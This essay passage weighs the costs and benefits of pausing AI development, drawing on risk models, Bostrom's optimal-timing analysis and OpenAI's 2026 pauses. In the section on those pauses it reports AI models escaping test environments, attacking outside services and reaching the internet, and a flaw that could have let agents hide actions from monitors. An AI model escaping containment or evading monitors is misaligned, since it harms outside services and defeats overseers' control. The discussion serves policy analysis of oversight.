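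A good policy response also makes acceleration safer here. Once the planner has begun paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the policy response raises the threshold from 1 to 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety includes both kinds of work. One method for detecting deception might serve every developer, but the time experts spend testing one model is unavailable for testing another.

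The planner may not stay in charge, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI and finds that the AI could be expected to take the risk of extinction into account. But if its values became locked in before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, the AI might underestimate the risk and do nothing to reduce it, in which case the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts would never happen.

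In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all technological growth. It is much less informative about delaying one technology for a year or two, because the effect of that delay on risk depends on what people do with the time.

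### What people could do with the time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers and governments do. He recalls people who imagined building AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, a comparison he rejects. The first part of the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

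Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully and to work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) and testing. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Some safeguards take time however much money a company spends. Evaluators have to learn how a company works, and a government needs months or years to pass a law.

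Other safety work cannot begin until the later systems exist. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but a new, more persistent model often looked for ways around those limits. Researchers who had spent a year studying only the earlier models might never have seen this problem.

A year of waiting may therefore be more useful at one stage than at another. Suppose that the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk is 10 per cent. If a year's work on today's systems would lower the transition risk only to 9.95 per cent, waiting now would slightly reduce the chance of survival. If a year's work on the last generation before advanced AI would lower it to 8 per cent, waiting at that stage would raise the chance of survival by about 1.9 percentage points. This favours pausing late, although developers who wait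 for the last safe moment may miss it, especially if a model can already break out of its test environment.

A pause can also backfire if compute overhang leads to a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. We can estimate the effect from the formula for transition risk. Suppose that developers stop for a year and then complete two years' progress in the next. If ζ is 1, the transition risk is the same as without the pause. If ζ is 2, it doubles, because the pause year adds no risk and the next year is four times as dangerous as a normal one. In that case, the pause makes the transition riskier unless it also halves the danger of each step. People who want to slow AI because fast progress is especially dangerous should therefore worry most about this rebound. Limiting the pace of progress after the pause would avoid the problem.

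Holding back products without slowing research could cause a similar jump for everyone outside the labs. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Developers would have longer to test each system, but hospitals, banks and governments would have to adjust to several years of progress at once.

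The simplest way a pause can fail is that nobody uses it to reduce the transition risk. That risk then stays at 10 per cent while the state risk accumulates, as in the bottom row of the first table.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other unnamed services. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

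OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety. But smaller training runs and other research continued.

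OpenAI used the time to separate risky programs from the internet and from each other, and to monitor far more of what its models did. Its staff now aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the warning concerns a critical security boundary, they have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise stop the activity. The company says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of that research concerned safety, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first so that it could resume sooner.

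The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is a small real example of the sacrifice in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If work that took 100 units of computing power now takes 120, x is about 0.83 for that work. Unlike a two-week pause, this sacrifice lasts as long as the monitoring does.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments that summer, before the six-week delay to pretraining that it announced for November.

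OpenAI's wider pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

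One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, so the repair also helped people outside the company. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

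These are real repairs, made in days, and the best evidence so far that developers can use a pause well. At a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 11 days add a risk of about three in 100,000. If the September pause had delayed the whole AI transition by 11 days, it would have needed to lower the transition risk by only that much to be worthwhile. One company's pause probably delayed the transition by less, since others kept working, and so added less risk.

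Nobody measured how far the transition risk fell, though. Finding and fixing a flaw makes one kind of escape less likely, but we don't know how many flaws remain undiscovered. We also can't tell how much of the work OpenAI would have done without stopping, since it could have assigned the same engineers to security while training continued. And a sandbox that contains today's agents may not be secure enough for much more capable ones.

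### Calls for a longer slowdown, and the refusals

Amodei asks for an extra year or two, which is at least 33 times as long as OpenAI's September pause. We cannot assume that a delay of that length would produce 33 times the results, because OpenAI began with flaws that its agents could find within days. Problems in alignment or interpretability might take years to solve, or work on them might yield nothing in a year or two. If safety work has diminishing returns, short pauses after an incident will look more productive per day than long ones.

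His proposal begins with the independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its competitors did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and the last step would be to seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the call for a slower pace and also promised to admit evaluators.

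Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the American and Chinese reactions were hostile. President Trump refused to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both objections concern who would gain from a slowdown, and either could be right even if the extra time made AI safer.

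In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is likely to end badly, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Such a company might choose a pace that protects its lead, or use the extra time for work that helps its business more than it helps safety.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make superintelligence acceptably safe. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate for what the company is trying to build. If he is right, OpenAI would hardly reduce the transition risk by fixing every flaw its agents found.

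## How a delay could change who holds power and which values prevail

Even if humanity would survive the AI transition with or without a delay, a delay could change which country or company is ahead when advanced AI arrives, how many people share control of it, and what they want to do with it. If MacAskill is right that AI could make political arrangements last indefinitely, these effects could last far longer than the delay. They depend largely on who takes part in the delay and when it happens.

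### Starting later or going slower

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues for slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Slowing it would postpone many decisions at once, such as who commands the most capable systems, what rights digital minds have and who may claim resources in space. People would then have more time to think about each decision before it became permanent. MacAskill has not examined the proposal in depth, and he expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

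Slowing the explosion is different from postponing its start. Suppose it would begin in January 2030 and compress ten years of ordinary progress into one. If it began a year later at the same speed, a legislature that needs six months to pass a law would still fall five years behind in that time. If it began on time but took two years, it would end on the same date as in the first case, December 2031, but the legislature would fall only two and a half years behind. Lawmakers would also have an extra year to watch what the new systems did, and could use those systems for advice. A later start is more useful for slow work that does not need advanced AI, such as negotiating a treaty or training inspectors.

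MacAskill sees two obstacles to a slowdown. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would both prefer that everyone go slowly, but each gains by racing if the other holds back. The other is that governments would find it hard to enforce limits on software, and better software alone might make AI far more capable. He is encouraged that leaders already in power have a lot to lose. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten both the Chinese and American governments, so they might want to slow down. Each would probably also find out if the other cheated and could respond, which makes cooperation easier.

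The speed of the explosion makes this harder, as MacAskill recognises. If AI is improving at ten times its usual pace, a country that cheats for two months before anyone notices gains 20 months of ordinary progress. Rivals would find it easier to trust an agreement that took effect before the explosion and limited its speed from the start.

Governments could also limit things that are easy to see and slow to build, such as chips and power stations. They could require human supervision of robots, or safety tests for any AI that helps develop other AI. MacAskill suggests giving AI systems the right to payment for their work, which would slow progress by making their labour more expensive. Countries could agree not to claim resources in space for now. This would greatly lower the limit on industrial growth, because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. But if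 only the more responsible countries adopt such rules, the rules will hold back only those countries.

### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might be able to fully automate AI research. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches that point first, and software improvements drive a fast intelligence explosion. Few governments or industries outside software use AI much, and no binding international agreements exist.

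By 2035, the United States is probably still ahead, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Society has had years to get used to systems like today's, and the intelligence explosion is probably slower. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life.

Two researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if AI did not take control from people. They assumed that a near-best future requires four things to go right, and multiplied the probabilities of those four things. Each probability is conditional on everything in the rows above it having gone well. Mia's figure comes first.

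| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources does not happen | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
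| Resulting value, where a near-best future is 1 | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

"Good enough" values are those that would lead people to want a near-best future after careful reflection. Will's totals are lower than Mia's mainly because he thinks such values are much rarer. Both give the 2035 scenario the highest value. Mia puts it 29 per cent above the 2027 scenario and 93 per cent above the 2045 one, while Will's figures are 54 and 58 per cent. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her 93 per cent to about 75 per cent but leave the ranking unchanged.

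Mia's reasoning about concentrated power shows why the best date falls in the middle. She considers the chance that the United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of dominance and a 22 per cent chance of a coup if that happens, which adds about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of dominance and a 50 per cent chance that a tiny group would then control everything, which adds 5 points.

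By 2035, the American contribution to the total risk has fallen to 5.5 points because institutions have had longer to prepare, but the Chinese contribution has risen to 15. By 2045, the American contribution is about 2.5 points and the Chinese about 25. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk at first but raises it later, as the growing chance of Chinese dominance outweighs the improvement in American safeguards.

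A joint pause might lower the risk of an American coup without raising China's chance of dominance. If each country's chance of dominance stayed at its 2027 level while the risk of an American coup fell to 10 per cent, as Mia expects it to by 2035, the total risk would be 13.5 per cent instead of 20.5. The pause would have to stop China from catching up, so China would have little reason to agree to it unless it got something in return.

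The comparison is also a poor guide to deliberate delays because Forethought expects a slower explosion in the later scenarios. If AI arrives in 2035 because improving it proved difficult, further improvements are likely to be difficult too. A pause postpones the research without making it harder. An eight-year pause might bring better laws and more experience with existing systems, but the explosion afterwards could still be as fast as in the 2027 scenario, or faster if chips had accumulated.

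A delay could also change whose advice developers take. Many people who worry about AI safety work at or with the leading American companies. Forethought thinks they would probably have less influence if a government took over AI development or China moved ahead. Concerns that few people share, such as the welfare of digital minds, might then get less attention.

Before making the estimates, Mia and Will thought that later dates were likely to be better. Afterwards, they found this far from obvious, and thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The figures are guesses, so a government could not use them to choose a date to aim for. But the estimated differences are large. The value of the future rises by an average of 3 to 6 per cent a year as the date moves from 2027 to 2035, then falls at a similar rate. Even if the true effects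 were a thousand times smaller, they would still exceed the one part in a million that a year's postponement loses in a million-year future.

### One developer pauses, or all of them

A pause by a single developer can be a trajectory change, because it may change who builds advanced AI first while barely delaying its arrival. Suppose an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause if everyone else carries on at the same speed and nobody makes up lost time.

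| Who pauses for a year | Who arrives first | Delay in first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Its American rival | 2 months |
| All American companies | The Chinese company | 7 months |
| All companies everywhere | The leading American company | 12 months |

A pause by the leading company alone makes the future worse if its rival is less careful or less accountable. The pause changes very little if the two companies would use advanced AI in much the same way.

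Two months is a realistic lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests in its Capabilities Index. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model has held it for about seven weeks. A company that stopped for a year would almost certainly lose its lead, and even the six weeks that Anthropic announced could be enough.

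The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. It depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If the companies with closed models stopped for longer than that gap while open-weight developers kept going, the most capable AI might be free for anyone to use, including people who would remove its safeguards.

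The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

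Stanford University's AI Index reaches a very different conclusion, according to Business Today (2026). It describes the performance gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. The four-month gap that Epoch found for open-weight models corresponded to only 8 points on an index where the leading models scored nearly 160.

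80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the case against slowing down, which is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful technology in history if the United States slowed down. As an example, it quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

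This assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that. Chinese companies partly follow American ones by training on the answers of American models (known as distillation), copying proven methods and buying training data once it becomes cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without doing this. American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could still learn from existing models, but would have to do more of the work themselves to surpass those models. The seven-month delay in the table may therefore be too short.

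ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to do research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies kept developing models but released them later, the lead might even grow, because Chinese rivals would have to wait longer to learn from them through distillation. These estimates are for a slowdown and are less likely to hold for a complete stop. There is also little evidence of how much distillation helps, and Chinese companies may depend on it less than ChinaTalk suggests.

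MacAskill suggests building a lead before slowing down. The United States could invest heavily in AI, restrict chip exports, protect its models from theft and recruit Chinese researchers. It could then stop or slow down during the most dangerous stage. With a nine-month lead, it could pause for up to nine months without losing first place, if its rivals kept up their pace. But building the lead means going faster beforehand, and may persuade China to race harder.

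The alternative is a bargain in which China lets the United States go first, and the United States promises to share power and wealth and to respect Chinese sovereignty. MacAskill argues that America should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee removes the one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and the last fifth of so much wealth would add little to anyone's life. The hard part is making a promise that China could still rely on after America became much more powerful.

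### Power for the people who enforce the pause

Every developer will stop only if someone can check that the others have stopped too. Inspectors might have to track chips, visit data centres and monitor researchers, and some authority would have to shut down anyone who broke the rules. A government with these powers could ban private companies from developing AI while secretly continuing its own work, so the pause would give it a monopoly.

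MacAskill sees a strong risk that plans based on one leader or one project will create a single, extremely powerful organisation. He thinks the most promising versions are a leading country with several competing companies and strong protections against a takeover, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project that includes the whole world. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could also limit the leader's power because the chip industry depends on them. A joint project with China looks politically impossible now, but MacAskill points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war.

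Racing can concentrate power too. In Mia's estimates, the risk of an American coup is highest in the 2027 scenario, when the explosion is fastest and institutions are least prepared. If enforcing a pause added 5 percentage points to the risk that a tiny group would take control, but the extra time removed 10, the pause would still lower that risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect, and both would depend on how the pause was designed. For instance, inspectors from several countries could watch one another, while a single national agency could more easily serve whoever controlled it.

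### When a pause never ends

Stronger enforcement makes it harder to cheat on a pause, but also easier to prolong one after its purpose has gone. MacAskill hopes that leaders will agree to slow down because they do not want to risk their position in a new world order. The same leaders might never feel safe enough to resume development. Barnett's warning about temporary moratoria could come true this way too, despite his later view that nobody can hold AI back for long.

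MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and these came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first agreements were temporary. A pause on AI could have an expiry date for the same reasons, although MacAskill notes that countries might spend huge resources competing for influence before each renewal.

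An expiry date does not guarantee that a pause will end. If governments had to renew a pause every five years and had a 90 per cent chance of doing so each time, the pause would last 50 years on average and have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than a century. If renewal became routine and the chance rose to 99 per cent, the average would be 500 years. Making each renewal harder than the last, for example by requiring a larger majority, might be safer.

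If a halt to AI development never ends, civilization never reaches the states that require advanced AI, even if every official calls the halt temporary or an "indefinite delay" and no law makes it permanent. A permanent cap on AI capability likewise rules out the states that require AI above the cap, although progress below it can continue.

A permanent halt can lose far more value than a temporary delay. Suppose the million-year civilization produces 1 unit of value a year today and would eventually produce 10, but only with advanced AI. With a fixed end time, a one-year delay loses 9 units, while a permanent halt loses about 9 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of permanence would add an expected loss as large as that from the delay itself. If a pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it would have to make the future about 0.9 per cent better in other ways to be worthwhile.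 A halt would avoid the risks of the AI transition, but if those risks totalled 10 per cent, the expected loss from halting would still be about 8 million units.

The loss would be much smaller, about 9,000 units, if civilization could reach the same standard of living without advanced AI but took a thousand years longer. The halt would still be a trajectory change, because the society would be different, but most of its effect on value would come from the wait. People who expect AI to leave civilization worse off than it is today might welcome a permanent halt. They would have to defend it as a better direction for civilization, since the argument that little is lost by waiting applies only if the wait ends.

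## What a delay costs people alive now

Even if a pause ends on time, some people will die before it does. A one-year delay uses up a millionth of a million-year future, so a rise of about one part in a million in the chance of survival makes up for it. Someone with 40 years left to live loses a fortieth of their future, so their chance of surviving the AI transition would have to rise by 2.5 per cent to make up for it, for instance from 80 to 82 per cent. A ten-year delay would need a rise of 25 per cent, from 80 per cent to certainty.

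These figures still treat the loss as a delay for everyone, but some people would die before the benefits arrived. If a delay moved an AI-enabled cure for a fatal disease from 2035 to 2036, society would get the cure a year late, but patients who died of the disease in 2035 would never get it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented even a small share of these, a year's delay would result in a great many deaths.

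How much these deaths should count against a delay depends on whether benefits to later people can make up for them. On an impersonal view they can, because a happy life that begins in 2100 matters as much as one already under way. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, who in this case are mostly those already alive. The possible lives of people who do not yet exist then give us no reason to wait. Human extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations would not make it worse.

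### Now or never

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this working paper and leaves the impersonal view for future work. In 2003 he argued from the impersonal view that utilitarians should put safety first. He now compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway.

His simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (slightly over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, life expectancy is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability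 x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, the average person would have 42 expected years instead of 40, made up of a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of none.

The limit changes if superintelligence also makes life better, or if it lengthens life by only 20 years.

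| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom replied to critics that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, if the assumptions hold, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

### Waiting for safer AI

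In practice we can also launch later, when safety work has made AI less dangerous. Bostrom supposes that the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate m₀, which drops to m₁ after a successful launch. The launch date that gives people alive now the most expected years of life is

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

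or immediately if the result is negative. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). With m₀ at 2.5 per cent, the rate that gives an average of 40 more years, and the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, they should launch once it reaches 18.6 per cent.

The next table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column of results after the first adds one more assumption.

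| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Diminishing returns too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
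| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

If only years of life count and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. If it improves by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At 10 per cent a year the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 50 per cent a year it is shorter, because the safety work is finished sooner.

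Discounting here means pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. In this model, impatient people wait longer for superintelligence, because discounting shrinks what they could gain far more than what they could lose. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as only about 33, while the 40 years of ordinary life count as about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

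Discounting the future can instead favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better, because waiting delays that improvement. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Discounting lowers the risk at which people should launch from 18.6 to 15.1 per cent if quality of life stays the same, but raises it from about 19 to 34 per cent if life would become immeasurably better. No improvement in quality of life can raise it above 34 per cent, because people still have to survive the launch to benefit.

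Bostrom adds diminishing returns to extra years of life, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He uses a figure from health economics that makes a life 35 times as long only about 14 times as good. By itself, this would lower the 97 per cent limit to about 93 per cent. In the table, it lengthens most delays by a year or so, with the largest increases when safety improves slowly.

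How much risk people should accept depends heavily on whether they take the person-affecting view. If the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who counts only years of life for people alive now should wait 9.4 years, then accept an 18.6 per cent chance that everyone dies. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 38 years, until the transition risk is just under 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take greater risks than would be rational for humanity. He warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a selfish developer who would otherwise have held back might launch once the odds improved a little.

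Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays, though. A death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people alive now will die decades from now, but the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. For a launch in the next few years, the relevant figure is the share of people who die each year while waiting, which is under 0.8 per cent. If we use that rate and allow for the ageing of people alive now, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about ten years.

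### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

In the models so far, someone could launch superintelligence today, and safety improves steadily. Bostrom then splits the wait into the time needed to build a system capable of superintelligence and a deliberate pause before its full deployment. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help them. In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year. It then returns to its pace before the system was built for several years, and after that becomes very slow.

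On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how fast to build the system, they should often build it sooner than they otherwise would, so that the productive period begins earlier. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, superintelligence would become available in five years by default, and the best plan launches it after 1.3 years.

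Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep waiting after failures, which helps only if developers are willing to act on the results.

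The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress at the end, and nobody has measured how large that would be. It also depends on developers pausing at that point. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he accepts that current leads last only a few months, and an industry that has raced to build the system may be unable to stop for even that long.

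Other medical progress would also change the best length of a pause. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, most people alive today could expect to live through a 50-year delay. Bostrom calculates that their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than their current risk over ten years. But he thinks it more likely that systems just short of superintelligence would raise death rates, for example by helping people make bioweapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

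### Who would want to hurry

The best date differs greatly from person to person. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. For someone who expects to live ten more years, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. If only years of life count, she loses nothing by waiting while she stays that healthy, so she should want to wait for as long as safety work keeps lowering the risk.

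People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving priority to the worse off, as many theories of social welfare do, favours an earlier launch. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth is not a reason to wait.

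If about 70 years is a full life and later years add little, the young might have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would deprive a child of most of what life offers, which an old person has already had. Bostrom rejects this view because people may value extra years less only when old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

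The people who decide may not be typical either. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on the paper, points out that many Western politicians are old and so would have an extra reason to rush.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's focus on people alive now. He fears that policymakers will remember the case for hurrying, and that Bostrom can then disown it by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Several commenters made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that he had earlier done the same with the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. He states in the paper that it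 does not support any particular policy.

Another objection is that people want not only a long and pleasant life for themselves, but also for their children to live and humanity to continue. Häggström thinks most people would be appalled at risking everyone's life for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

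That reply does not cover concern for future generations, and even modest concern makes a large difference. One commenter proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay then rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. It is hard to establish whether people care that much. Some commenters cited climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste as evidence that they do, while others cited falling birth rates and continued emissions as evidence that they don't. Bostrom said that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on protecting people not yet born.

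The medical benefits are also assumed. Superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or might do so only for the rich. If one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else lived the 40 more years they would have lived anyway, average life expectancy after launch would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 77 per cent.

Commenters also asked why the paper gives no probability that doctors will learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, since success could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful.

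The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* lists outcomes worse than extinction among its main omissions, and some commenters feared that whoever controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a tenth of failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as a good life is good, the limit would fall to 88 per cent. It would fall much further if we gave suffering more weight than happiness.

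A more basic problem is how the models count deaths. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die, so a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A commenter objected that almost nobody would agree to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. But anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to think a 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, because the survivors could rebuild.

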